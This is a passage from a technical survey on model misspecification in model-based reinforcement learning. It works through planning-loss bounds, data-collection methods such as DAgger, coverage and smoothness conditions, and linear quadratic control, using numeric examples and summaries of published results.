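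With infinitely dense data and unlimited computation, the search finds the best policy the class can produce, so the learning bias is zero. Joseph and colleagues also argue that, with limited data, the search does no worse on average than maximum likelihood. That argument is weaker because their error bound applies to the average estimate for a policy fixed in advance, while the search tends to select policies whose estimates happen to be too high. They leave a high-probability guarantee to future work.

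### Results in simulation and in water

Joseph and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In *mountain car*, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It receives a reward of -1 per step until it reaches the goal or 500 steps have passed. They added a rock that slows the car and a second valley where gravity is four times as strong. The model class left out the rock and had to use the same two parameters for both valleys. In *cart-pole*, a moving cart balances a pole for up to 500 steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. The model class included the masses of the cart and pole and the pole's length, but not wind.

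| Task | Unmodelled effect | Maximum likelihood | Reward-based search | Planning with the true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | No rock | -500 | -100 | -98 |
| | Rock, 0.010 | -500 | -116 | -107 |
| | Rock, 0.030 | -500 | -241 | -154 |
| | Rock, 0.045 | -500 | -500 | -241 |
| Cart-pole | No wind | 449 | 457 | 464 |
| | Wind, 0.2 | 185 | 390 | 447 |
| | Wind, 0.3 | 43 | 385 | 413 |
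| | Wind, 1.0 | 9 | 235 | 278 |

Maximum likelihood fails on mountain car even without a rock, because data from the second valley distort the parameters for the first. When Joseph and colleagues removed those data by hand, maximum likelihood scored -98 without a rock and -182 with a rock of size 0.005, but -500 with any larger rock. Reward-based search did well with small rocks and got worse as they grew. With a rock of size 0.045, the search never reached the goal, although a planner with the true dynamics could.

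On cart-pole, we can estimate how much of the loss comes from each bias. With a wind of 0.2 and 20,000 episodes of data, maximum likelihood scored 171, the search scored 387 and planning with the true dynamics scored 447. The class therefore contains a model whose plan scores about 387, so learning bias accounts for at least 216 of maximum likelihood's loss of 276, and representational bias for at most 60. More data did not help maximum likelihood, which also scored 171 with 50 episodes.

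A large table of transition counts avoids most of the misspecification but needs much more data. After 500 episodes on mountain car with a rock of 0.005, the table scored -468 and reward-based search scored -135. The table reached -112 after 5,000 episodes. On cart-pole, the table needed about 50,000 episodes to match planning with the true dynamics. Reward-based search was close to its own best score after a few hundred episodes but levelled off below the score from planning with the true dynamics.

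The third test used the plate in flowing water, with the standard cart-pole equations, which leave out the fluid, as the model class. Joseph and colleagues recorded 316 episodes, about 45 minutes of data, from hand-designed controllers that never kept the plate upright for more than a few seconds. They then ran each learned controller ten times, for up to 10 seconds a run.

| Episodes of data | Maximum likelihood | Table of counts | Reward-based search |
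|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7 s | 1.4 s | 2.3 s |
| 150 | 1.0 s | 0.7 s | 6.3 s |
| 316 | 0.8 s | 1.1 s | 10 s |

With all the data, reward-based search kept the plate upright for the full 10 seconds in every run. A very inaccurate model class therefore contained a model good enough for control, and maximum likelihood did not find it. The repeated runs measure how consistently each controller performed, but not how much the result would vary with different recorded episodes.

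### Competing with the best policy in the class

*Agnostic learning* compares the agent with the best achievable within the class rather than the true optimum, whether or not the class contains the truth. Rohatgi and colleagues make this comparison for sequence models, with the factor C. Learning bias is the corresponding comparison for policies.

A plan can satisfy an agnostic guarantee and still be bad, as pulling out is at the junction with a side-road reward of 0.75. If the loss comes entirely from representational bias, the engineer has to change the model class rather than the fitting method to recover it.

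The agnostic comparison also bounds the full planning loss. From the starting state, the best policy in the class does at least as well as the plan made in the nearest model, so it loses at most gamma eps_real/(1-gamma)^2. A learner that finds this policy therefore satisfies the bound without identifying the nearest model, which avoids the problem with maximum likelihood.

Finding the best policy by direct trial requires no model fitting but can take many trials. Suppose the class produces 100 different policies and gamma is 0.9, so returns lie between 0 and 10. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,000 real episodes per policy are enough to estimate every value to within 0.5 with probability 0.99. The policy with the highest estimate then has a value within 1 of the best in the class, however wrong the models are, but the agent has run 200,000 episodes. Joseph and colleagues needed only 316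 episodes in the water channel because they evaluated every candidate on the same recordings.

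## Where the model is wrong, and which data reveal it

The planning-loss bound depends on the largest L1 error over all state-action pairs. An agent cannot measure that error without plenty of data on every pair, including pairs it may never visit. The bound can also be vacuous because of an error that causes no loss, such as a driving model being badly wrong about a mountain track that no sensible route uses. A finer bound weights each error by how often a policy visits that state-action pair.

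### Weighting errors by where a policy goes

Suppose the car starts in state s0 and follows policy pi in the true environment. At every step we stop it with probability 1-gamma, and when it stops we write down its state and action. The pairs we collect over many runs follow the *discounted distribution* of pi, written d(pi). A visit at step t has weight (1-gamma) gamma^t.

This distribution comes out of the identity behind the simulation lemma. In the version that follows the true environment's trajectories,

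Q^pi - Qhat^pi = gamma (I - gamma P*^pi)^-1 (P* - P-hat) Vhat^pi,

where Vhat^pi is the policy's value in the model. Each row of the inverse matrix lists the discounted number of visits to every pair from one starting pair. The entries of a row add up to 1/(1-gamma), and dividing by this total gives the discounted distribution. The error in the policy's value is therefore exactly gamma/(1-gamma) times the average one-step error under d(pi).

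Centring limits each one-step error to the L1 distance divided by 2(1-gamma). If eps(pi) is the average L1 distance under d(pi), then

|V(s0; pi, M*) - V(s0; pi, M-hat)| ≤ gamma eps(pi) / (2 (1-gamma)^2).

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, states this result without centring. He says error accumulates linearly in the horizon because he leaves the largest possible value as a separate factor.

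At the junction from the driving example, the worst-case lemma bounded the forecast error at 13.5, but the real error was 1.35. The car meets the junction only once, at the start, so with gamma = 0.9 the junction's weight is 0.1 and the average model error is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The new bound is 45 × 0.03 = 1.35, equal to the real forecast error.

For planning loss, we again add the amount by which the model undervalues the best policy to the amount by which it overvalues the agent's plan. Starting from s0,

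planning loss ≤ gamma / (2 (1-gamma)^2) × ( eps(pi*) + eps(pi-hat) ).

The model needs to be accurate only where the best policy or the plan goes. When the side road at the junction has a reward of 0.82, the best policy takes the side road, whose outcome the model predicts correctly, while the plan pulls out. The bound on the loss is 1.35, and the actual loss is 1.08.

Training the model on recordings of a good driver can keep eps(pi*) small. The other term is harder to control because the agent can compute where its plan will go only after fitting the model.

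### The price of data from another distribution

Let nu be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. The *coverage coefficient* of a policy, c(pi), is the largest ratio of d(pi) to nu over all pairs. If a policy spends 20% of its discounted time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, its coefficient is at least 20. An average error of eps_nu in the data can become an error of at most c(pi) eps_nu along the policy's path, so

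planning loss ≤ gamma / (2 (1-gamma)^2) × ( c(pi*) + c(pi-hat) ) × eps_nu.

Ross and Bagnell (2012) proved this bound in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that collects data once, fits a model and plans. They call this procedure Batch and give examples where the bound holds with equality.

A model with an average error of 1% can produce a very bad plan. Suppose a driver chooses each day between a main road, which gives a reward of 0.6, and a mountain pass, which gives 1. The main road is safe, but half the trips over the pass wreck the car, and a wrecked car earns nothing from then on. The driver's records contain one trip over the pass for every 199 on the main road. The model class contains two models.

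| | Chance of a wreck, main road | Chance of a wreck, pass | Average L1 error in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.010 |
| Model B | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.080 |

Model A is closer to the truth on average and has the higher likelihood, however many records the driver collects. With gamma = 0.9, the pass is worth 9.78 in model A and the main road 5.87, so a driver who plans with model A takes the pass. The pass is actually worth 1.82 and the main road 6, so the driver loses 4.18. If the average error had stayed at 0.01 along both policies, the loss could not have exceeded 0.9.

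Along the planned route, however, the average error is 0.18, because the car spends 18% of its discounted time on the pass before the wreck, where model A is off by 0.995. The plan's coverage coefficient, counting only pairs where a model can be wrong, is 36, and the bound is 16.7, which is vacuous.

Ross and Bagnell point out that a model can easily underestimate the cost of regions with few data, and planning then steers the agent towards those regions, so the agent does not encounter these errors by chance. Overestimates can also persist. If a model overestimates the danger of the best road, the agent stays away and never collects the data that would correct the error.

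With Batch, the safest choice is often to sample all state-action pairs equally, which keeps every coverage coefficient at or below the number of pairs. That number is 20 for 10 states and two actions, but more than a billion for the car described by 30 yes-or-no features. Sampling equally also usually requires a simulator that the agent can set to any state.

### Collecting data from the current plan

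Ross and Bagnell remove the plan's coverage coefficient by collecting data from the plan itself. They adapted their method from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm for imitating an expert, and kept the name. It works as follows:

1. Choose any model in the class and compute its optimal policy.
2. Collect a batch of real transitions. Half come from a fixed exploration distribution nu, such as recordings of an expert. The other half come from running the current policy, stopping with probability 1-gamma at each step and keeping the last transition.
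3. Add the batch to all earlier data and refit the model.
4. Compute the optimal policy of the new model and return to step 2.

After N rounds, the agent either keeps the best policy it has found or picks one of the N policies at random at the start of each run.

The guarantee follows from the even split. In each round, the loss depends on the model's error under the current policy's distribution and on its error under d(pi*), which is at most c(pi*) times its error under nu. The batch is an equal mixture of nu and the current policy's distribution, so the errors under these two distributions add up to twice the error on the batch. Since c(pi*) is at least 1, the round's loss is at most c(pi*) gamma/(1-gamma)^2 times the error on the batch.

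It remains to keep the batch errors small. A learner is *no-regret* if its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. With such a learner and an exact planner,

average planning loss ≤ c(pi*) gamma / (1-gamma)^2 × ( eps_class + eps_regret ).

Here eps_class is the lowest average L1 error that any single model in the class achieves on the distributions from all rounds, and eps_regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. In practice the learner maximises likelihood, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the L1 error in terms of the KL divergence.

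On the mountain road, the first plan takes the pass, so about 9% of the new data come from there instead of 0.5%. Model B now fits better, and the driver returns to the main road. But the pass then makes up only 0.25% of each new batch, so model A's fit gradually improves relative to B's, and the driver tries the pass again in about one round in seven. The average loss is 0.6, compared with 4.18 under Batch, and the best policy in the sequence loses nothing. The last policy might take either the pass or the main road, so Ross and Bagnell guarantee the average and the best policy but not the last.

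When the class contains only models A and B, refitting to all the data is not a no-regret method, because it uses each model in exactly the rounds that favour the other. Refitting becomes no-regret if the class also contains all blends of A and B. The driver then takes the pass in about one round in eight, for an average loss of 0.53. The bound is about 2.6, so it is no longer vacuous.

The guarantee assumes that some model in the class predicts the collected data well on average. This is much weaker than realisability, but nobody can check it in advance, because the data depend on the policies the algorithm will try. Ross and Bagnell argue that the method either finds a good policy or shows that the class needs a better model. In a random environment the second case can be hard to recognise, because even the true model's log-likelihood is below zero, by an amount the agent does not know.

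The planner must also be close to optimal. Talvitie writes in *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* that this rarely holds in complex problems.

If an agent learns a finite MDP by simply counting transitions, the number of transitions it needs grows at the same rate as with naive sampling. The agent no longer has to sample every state-action pair, but its loss can exceed the target by a factor of order c(pi*).

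### Helicopters and learned world models

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. In one task, the helicopter had to hover despite random forces, with or without a delay of one time step in the controls. With the delay, the current state no longer determines what happens next, so no model in their linear class could be correct. In the other task, a "nose-in funnel", the helicopter had to fly four circles with its nose pointing at the centre. They compared three exploration distributions: noise around the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the expert with noise added to its controls.

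| Task | Transitions per round | Rounds | Total transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover, no delay | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Hover, delay of one step | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Nose-in funnel | 500 | 100 | 50,000 |

Over 20 repetitions of each experiment, DAgger learned to hover well with all three exploration distributions, while Batch did so with only one in each hover task. DAgger also beat Batch on the funnel with every distribution. In the hover tasks, DAgger eventually outperformed the expert, whose controller came from a linear approximation around the hovering position. Noise and delay often pushed the helicopter away from that position, and DAgger fitted its linear model to the states the helicopter reached.

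An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng used expert data only in the first round and data from its own policies afterwards. It improved at first and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of further exploration. A method that adjusted the hover controller directly, without a model, still had an average cost of about 15,000 after 100 rounds of 500 samples.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) applies the same idea to world models, which are neural networks that predict the outcomes of actions. It retrains a world model on the trajectories that its planner proposes, after a simulator has corrected them. According to the paper, needing a simulator during training is a major drawback because it rules out realistic settings.

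The alternative is to correct the model while the agent is acting. AdaJEPA does this by updating a world model after each executed action. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that AdaJEPA mainly corrects an offset shared by all candidate actions, and that correcting this offset alone gives 91% of the improvement in planning. Part of the offset is specific to one episode, so carrying the correction over to the next episode does not help and can hurt. This is a reason not to pool all the data the way DAgger does. The paper's own method separates lasting corrections from temporary ones and raises planning success by up to 22 percentage points over AdaJEPA.

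### Errors in places that policies rarely reach

Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that keeps learning over K episodes of H steps each. They measure its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. They assume *locally bounded misspecification*, meaning that some model in the class predicts the expected value of the next state with an average error of at most zeta over the states that any given policy visits. According to Li and Yang, earlier guarantees for model-based methods required a small error at every state-action pair.

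Their algorithm plans in the most optimistic model among those that fit past data almost as well as the best. It widens this set by an amount that depends on zeta, because otherwise the data could rule out the best available model. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of

sqrt(d) H K zeta + d H^1.5 sqrt(K),

where d is the eluder dimension, a measure of how many observations it takes to pin down a model's predictions elsewhere.

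Dividing the regret by K gives the loss per episode. The sampling term then falls as 1/sqrt(K), but the misspecification term stays at sqrt(d) H zeta however long the agent practises. If zeta = 0.01 and we ignore d and H, both terms of the total regret are 100 after 10,000 episodes. After a million episodes, the misspecification term is 10,000 and the sampling term is 1,000.

The condition is stricter than a bound on the average error alone, because it also requires the average fourth power of the error to be at most zeta^4. If a policy spends one ten-thousandth of its time in a state where the prediction is off by 1, zeta must be at least 0.1. The condition must also hold for every policy, including bad ones. Model A has a large zeta because one available policy drives over the pass.

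Li and Yang apply their theorem to weighted combinations of d known transition models, which include the company's blends of countries. Here, zeta is an average L1 distance. Values can be as large as H, so an L1 error of zeta can change the predicted value by H zeta/2. The printed bound omits this conversion. Including it adds another factor of H, so the permanent loss per episode again grows with the square of the horizon.

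An agent rarely knows zeta, so Li and Yang have it try guesses of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, running 1/g^2 episodes for each guess g. Once g is too small, the guarantee behind each new policy fails. The agent stops when the estimated value changes by more than a set multiple of g, and uses the previous policy from then on. This preserves the order of the regret bound.

### When the agent cannot collect more data

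An agent that has only a fixed dataset cannot use either method. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that coverage then affects the realisability gap as well as the sampling noise. In the paper's setting, a learner predicts a number using a class of predictors, at least one of which is within eps of the truth everywhere. It trains on one distribution and must predict on another, in which no case is more than C times as common as in training.

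Least squares can have a squared error of almost C eps^2 on the new distribution, even with unlimited data. Amortila and colleagues call this *misspecification amplification*. It happens because least squares may select a predictor that is nearly perfect on common cases and very wrong on rare ones.

The mountain road comes close to this worst case. Model B's wreck probabilities are never off by more than 0.04, but its mean squared error in the records is 0.0016, compared with 0.0012 for model A, so least squares selects A. Model A is off by 0.4975 on the pass, so its squared error there is 155 times model B's maximum of 0.04^2. If the driver uses only the pass, which makes up one in 200 records, C is 200.

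Their remedy, *disagreement-based regression*, compares each pair of predictors only on cases where they differ by at least 3 eps. On the main road, models A and B differ by 0.0375, which is below the threshold of 0.12, so the comparison ignores those records. On the pass they differ by 0.4975, and the comparison favors model B. In general, the selected predictor's squared error on the new distribution is at most 17 eps^2, plus a sampling term that still grows with C but shrinks as the amount of data increases.

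Like Yatracos's estimator, the method has to search over pairs, and Amortila and colleagues say that it does not appear to be computationally tractable.

They also apply it to agents that learn action values directly instead of a transition model. If C covers every policy the class can produce, and eps is the largest error in fitting one value-iteration update, the permanent part of the loss falls from the order of sqrt(C) eps/(1-gamma) to eps/(1-gamma). With C = 200, this removes a factor of about 14. Under a weaker notion of coverage, which compares only the errors that functions in the class can make, earlier lower bounds imply that no method can avoid the amplification. Counting transitions avoids the amplification when C is finite, but the data needed grows with the number of states.

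The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as an open problem how to learn from fixed data when the model is misspecified and the data have only partial coverage. A wrong model changes which states matter, and therefore which data the agent needs, so the two errors do not simply add up. On the mountain road, a driver needs records of the pass when planning with model A but not with model B.

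The thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies which properties of a policy class let an agent use a reasonable amount of data to find a policy that performs about as well as the best one in the class.

### States that only the model generates

The average-case lemma seems to conflict with practice, where models are known for errors that compound over long predictions. Jiang argues that, in theory, these errors accumulate no worse than those of model-free methods, and suggests that the problem is how practitioners measure one-step error. They often train a network to predict a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the observed one. If an approaching car turns left half the time and right half the time, the best such prediction is a car in the middle. No real car goes there, so the L1 distance between the predicted and true distributions is 2, the largest possible.

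If values change smoothly between nearby states, a small error in the predicted state causes only a small error in value. Suppose the environment is deterministic and moving a state by one unit changes its value in the model by at most L. A prediction that is off by x then causes a one-step value error of at most L x. The smoothness assumption suits many linear control problems, but it can fail when a few centimetres separate a safe pass from a collision.

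Even a correct reward function may be useless once a model generates an impossible state. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates this with Shooter, a simple video game in which each shot loses 1 point, a hit earns 10 and a bullseye earns 20. The model predicts each pixel from a small window of nearby pixels. If the window is too narrow, the model draws a misshapen explosion after a hit. A reward function that gives points only for the real explosion then awards nothing, so shooting in the model only loses points.

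Talvitie runs the same actions in the model and the game side by side, and trains the reward function to assign the game's reward to the model's state, however odd that state looks. He proves that the error in an action's value is then at most the discounted sum of the expected differences between the two reward sequences. The bound has no separate term for wrong states. It holds for deterministic environments when the planner evaluates actions using action sequences chosen without looking at the state, such as random ones.

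In the experiments, the planner tried 50 random sequences of 20 steps for each action, and Talvitie averaged the results over 50 trials. With the narrow window, DAgger's usual training of the transition model failed. A variant that trains the model to recover from its own wrong states also failed when he combined it with the perfect reward function. When he instead trained the reward function on the model's states, the variant performed about as well as planning with a perfect model.

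Talvitie's bound also suggests choosing the transition model itself by how well it predicts rewards. Jiang gives two counterexamples. In the first, a random event determines which of two actions will earn a reward of 1. The true model has an expected squared error of 1/2, because its simulated event often differs from the real one. A wrong model that always predicts a reward of 1/2 has an error of 1/4, so training selects it over the true model.

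The second counterexample is deterministic and has good coverage, with a coefficient of at most 2. A wrong model predicts the correct rewards except after one sequence of H actions, where it predicts 100 instead of 0. Data from random actions reveal the error only if they contain that exact sequence, which for H = 30 happens about once in a billion episodes. A learner that compares predicted and observed next states would detect the error almost at once.

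## Problems in which the loss is far below the bound

The driving example attains the exact bound only because three conditions hold together: the model rates the worse road as highly as the better one, the driver loses all future reward after a wreck, and the plan switches roads as soon as one looks slightly better. Many problems lack at least one of these conditions, and their loss can be much smaller than the bound, or zero.

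### Action gaps

The *action gap* of a state is the difference between the optimal values of its best and second-best actions. Suppose the optimal action values in M-hat are all within delta of those in M*. The model may undervalue the best action by up to delta and overvalue another by up to delta, so the best action still ranks first if the gap is more than 2 delta. If the gap is that large in every state the optimal policy visits, the plan is exactly optimal. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* uses this condition for an agent that chooses once from a list of candidates.

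A realisability gap therefore need not cause any permanent loss. At the junction, the model overvalues pulling out by 1.35, so the condition guarantees the right choice when the action gap is above 2.7. This happens when the side-road reward is below 0.4. The guarantee is conservative, because the car chooses correctly at any side-road reward below 0.7 or above 0.85.

When some states have small gaps, the loss depends on how often the plan visits them. A wrong choice costs at most 2 delta, and it can only happen where the gap is at most 2 delta, so

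planning loss ≤ 2 delta/(1-gamma) × (share of the plan's discounted time in states with a gap of at most 2 delta).

*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) similarly limits how much of an agent's stored experience can lie in states with small gaps. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) uses an exponent zeta such that the share of states with a gap below x is at most of order x^zeta. If this also holds for the states the plan visits, the loss is at most of order delta^(1+zeta)/(1-gamma). With zeta = 1, halving the error in the action values cuts this bound to a quarter.

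But gaps tend to be small in long tasks, where an agent can often recover from one bad choice. In the worst-case driving example with eps = 0.01, taking the back road for one day and then driving optimally loses only 0.99 out of 100. The plan takes the back road on every ordinary day, however, so it loses 0.99 on each of 66.9 discounted days, for a total of 66.2.

In that example, the error in the action values is 33, although the model misplaces only 0.005 of the probability in each transition. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) warns that errors which spread between states in this way can change which action ranks first, even when the gap is large. An engineer who knows only the total model error must use its worst-case effect, D, for delta. With gamma = 0.9 and eps = 0.05, the gap would then have to exceed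 3.7 in a problem where no policy is worth more than 10.

### Values that stay close together

One of the two factors of 1/(1-gamma) stands for the reward at stake in a single transition. If no state is much worse than any other, less is at stake. Let h be the *span* of the optimal values in M-hat, the largest minus the smallest. A corollary by Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, then gives, for known rewards,

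planning loss ≤ gamma eps h / (1-gamma).

The proof is Even-Dar and Mansour's argument with value iteration, except that the first update changes each value by at most gamma eps h/2. The span h is at most 1/(1-gamma), and setting it to this maximum gives the centred bound.

The planner has already computed these values, so the engineer can read h from them. Bozkurt and colleagues also give a version that uses the span of the true optimal values, but it has an extra factor of 1/(1-gamma).

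The span is small when mistakes are easy to undo. If the agent can get from any state to any other in the model in k steps on average, starting in a bad state lowers the value by at most k, because the agent can move to the best state and loses at most 1 per step on the way. If a wrong turn delays a driver by at most 5 steps, gamma = 0.99 and eps = 0.01, the loss is at most 4.95, compared with 99 for the centred bound. That is about 5% of the largest possible value, and it stays about 5% as the horizon grows. This smaller bound does not apply if the driver can wreck the car permanently.

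If a task's total reward never exceeds 1, its span is also at most 1, so the loss is at most gamma eps/(1-gamma). This is the discounted counterpart of the single-payoff bound.

Span also appears in related results. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers an agent that looks one step ahead in a learned model and uses approximate values beyond that. Its bound multiplies the transition error by half the span of the values and adds separate terms for errors in the costs and in the approximate values. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) uses the variation in values to bound the loss from planning over a shorter horizon. For example, a recommender system can treat each recommendation as a separate decision if today's choice does not affect the outcome of later ones. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle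 Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) shows that sampling noise also matters less when the span is small.

### Nearly identical models at the maximum L1 distance

In robotics, states are usually positions and velocities, and the model often predicts a single next state. Suppose a car will stop at 20.00 metres and the model predicts 20.01. The two distributions do not overlap, so their L1 distance is 2, the same as if the model had predicted 500 metres. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the distance is 2 whenever two deterministic predictions differ at all. Every L1 bound is then vacuous unless the horizon is very short.

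They use the *Wasserstein distance* instead, which is the smallest average distance by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the car it is 0.01 metres. If moving one unit changes the model's optimal value by at most L, the corollary by Bozkurt and colleagues becomes

planning loss ≤ 2 gamma L W / (1-gamma),

where W is the largest Wasserstein distance over all state-action pairs. With gamma = 0.9, W = 0.01 and L = 3, the loss is at most 0.54.

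Fan and Ramadge note that L can be of the order of 1/(1-gamma), which adds a second factor of the horizon to the one explicit in this bound. They note that L can be far larger where a small push can determine whether a robot falls.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, assume smoothness in the dynamics, rewards and policy rather than in the value function. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Let L_f, L_r and L_pi be the constants of the dynamics, reward and policy. If no predicted next state is off by more than eps_dyn and no predicted reward by more than eps_R, the policy's returns in the model and the true environment differ by at most

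eps_R/(1-gamma) + gamma L_r (1+L_pi) eps_dyn / ( (1-gamma)(1 - gamma L_f (1+L_pi)) ).

One step can stretch the distance between two trajectories by a factor of at most k = L_f (1+L_pi). The first prediction is therefore off by at most eps_dyn, the second by eps_dyn (1+k), the third by eps_dyn (1+k+k^2), and so on. The error in each reward is at most L_r (1+L_pi) times the corresponding distance, and the discounted sum of these reward error bounds gives the second term.

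The sum is finite only if gamma k is less than 1, which is the stability condition. Suppose gamma = 0.99 and L_r (1+L_pi) = 1. If k = 0.9, the second term is 908 times eps_dyn. If k = 1, it is 9,900 times eps_dyn, because the term again scales with the square of the horizon. If k = 1.011, gamma k exceeds 1 and there is no bound, a case that Timor and colleagues leave open.

The condition can fail even for a well-behaved controller. Let the next position be s + a and let the policy choose a = -0.5s, so that each step halves the distance to zero. Here L_f = 1 and L_pi = 0.5, so k = 1.5 and the condition fails whenever gamma is above two thirds. The controller's reaction increases k as if it drove the trajectories apart, although it brings them together. The bound also does not apply to policies that switch abruptly between actions, as the car does at the junction.

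Fan and Ramadge need a similar condition and show that an object controlled through its acceleration meets it if the time between decisions is short enough. But they hold gamma fixed per step, so shorter steps also shorten the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent looks in seconds. Suppose the acceleration changes by at most one unit per unit change in the state. With steps of 0.05 seconds and gamma = 0.9, the condition holds and the horizon is half a second. Raising gamma to 0.95 extends the horizon to one second, and the condition fails. It still fails with steps of 0.01 seconds if the horizon remains one second.

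Timor and colleagues compared their bound with the actual error in 150 synthetic test cases and 375 linear control problems on a bounded range of states. The bound held in all 525. In the median case it was about 65 times the actual error, though in the tightest cases the error came within 0.1% of the bound. Smoother learned models have a lower bound for the same prediction error, but forcing a model to be smoother can increase that error.

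### Costs without an upper limit

In many control problems, the penalty grows without limit as the distance from a target increases. The planning loss may then also grow without limit as the starting state moves farther from the target, making its maximum over all starting states infinite even for a very good plan.

Bozkurt and colleagues measure the loss relative to a weight w(s), which is at least 1 and grows with the cost. For example, w(s) might be 1 plus a multiple of the squared distance from the target. They require that the expected weight of the next state is at most kappa w(s), where gamma kappa is less than 1. States can drift outwards, but more slowly than discounting shrinks their importance. The result is

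planning loss from s ≤ w(s) (m1 + m2) / (1 - gamma kappa).

Both m1 and m2 measure how much one value-iteration update in the true environment changes the model's optimal values. The update follows the agent's plan for m1 and takes the best action for m2. Each state's change in value is divided by that state's weight, and the largest result is m1 or m2. Computing them requires the true environment, or an accurate but computationally demanding simulator, for only one update of each kind.

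Earlier work required the condition on the weights to hold for every policy. Bozkurt and colleagues require it only for a few, including the optimal policies of the two MDPs. This difference matters even when costs are bounded. In their inventory example, a shop's stock ranges from -500 to 500, where negative stock means unfilled orders. Average daily demand is 5 in the model instead of 4, and the storage cost is slightly too low. The model's plan restocks to 2 units, so after a while the stock stays between -8 and 2.

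The weighted bound is much tighter than the ordinary one in that range, but only slightly tighter over the full range. When Bozkurt and colleagues required the condition to hold for every policy, the weight could hardly vary with the stock, and the best choice was no weighting.

For linear systems with quadratic costs, a model can leave out the noise and still give the optimal plan. If the noise is Gaussian, such a model is at the maximum L1 distance from the true system. The weighted bound is zero once a constant is subtracted from the costs.

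### Smooth control problems

In the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), the next state is A x + B u plus noise, where x is the state, u is the control input, and A and B are matrices. The cost of a step is quadratic in x and u, and the best policy is u = K x for some matrix K. The agent estimates A and B and computes K as if the estimates were correct. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that if the estimates are off by at most eps (in spectral norm, the most a matrix can stretch a vector), then

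extra average cost per step ≤ C eps^2,

where C depends on the system. The reason is that K changes smoothly with the model. A small error in the model moves K slightly away from its best value, and near a minimum the cost curve is almost flat.

A system with one state variable shows both the benefit and its limits. Let the next state be 1.5x + u plus noise of variance 1, where x is the current state and u is the control, and let the cost at each step be x^2 + u^2. Without control, the state grows by half at every step, apart from the noise. The best controller has an average cost of 2.63. The table gives the extra cost when the model underestimates the coefficient 1.5.

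| Model's value | Error | Extra cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.050 |
| 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | infinite |

When the error is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the extra cost. With larger errors the controller reacts too weakly, and at an error of 0.7 it no longer stops the state from growing.

Mania and colleagues therefore require eps to be below a threshold that depends on the system. They also assume that every state and input has a cost and that the inputs can steer the system to any state. Dean and colleagues had earlier designed a controller to withstand model errors. Its guarantee is only linear in eps but holds for larger errors. Planning as if the model were correct is better than using this controller once the model is accurate enough, but riskier until then.

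The quadratic bound does not depend on where the model error comes from. Estimation error in such systems typically shrinks as 1/sqrt(N) with N samples, so its contribution to the loss shrinks as 1/N. A realisability gap adds a loss of order eps_real^2 that remains however large N is, if the gap is small enough for the theorem to apply.

Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024) studied this permanent part in an agent that learns while it acts, in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*. The agent models the dynamics as a weighted combination of fixed matrices, much as the driving company blends its countries. Let d be the distance between the space these matrices span and the one that contains the true dynamics. The agent starts with a controller known to be stable and refits the weights after periods that double in length. It returns to the first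 controller if the state or the new controller grows too large.

If ordinary operation reveals all the weights, the total extra cost after T steps is at most of the order of

log^2 T + d^2 T,

so the permanent cost per step is of the order of d^2. Otherwise the agent has to add random noise to its inputs in order to tell the weights apart. The bound then contains a term of the order of sqrt(T) log T, and the permanent cost rises to the order of sqrt(d). Part of the increase is the cost of the noise, whose variance is itself at least proportional to sqrt(d). With d = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the permanent cost is 0.0001 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A smooth problem can therefore lose the benefit of squaring if the agent has to disturb the system to learn about it.

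Both results require d to be small. Lee and colleagues simulated a linearised cart-pole with values of d too large for their theorems, and the predicted pattern still appeared. Without added noise, models with d between 0.1 and 0.2 had much lower extra cost at first than learning the dynamics from scratch, but did worse over long runs. With added noise, a model with d = 0.05 quickly did worse than learning from scratch. When Lee and colleagues learned the matrices from recordings of five related cart-poles, d was about 0.2, and the agent again did better at first and worse later.

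### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

In a problem with a few separate actions, a tiny change in the model can make the plan jump from one action to another. A penalty can remove the jump. *KL-regularised* objectives, which developers use to train language models on human feedback, subtract 1/eta times the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a fixed reference policy. Under the best policy, each action's probability is then proportional to its reference probability times exp(eta × its value), so the probabilities shift gradually as the values change.

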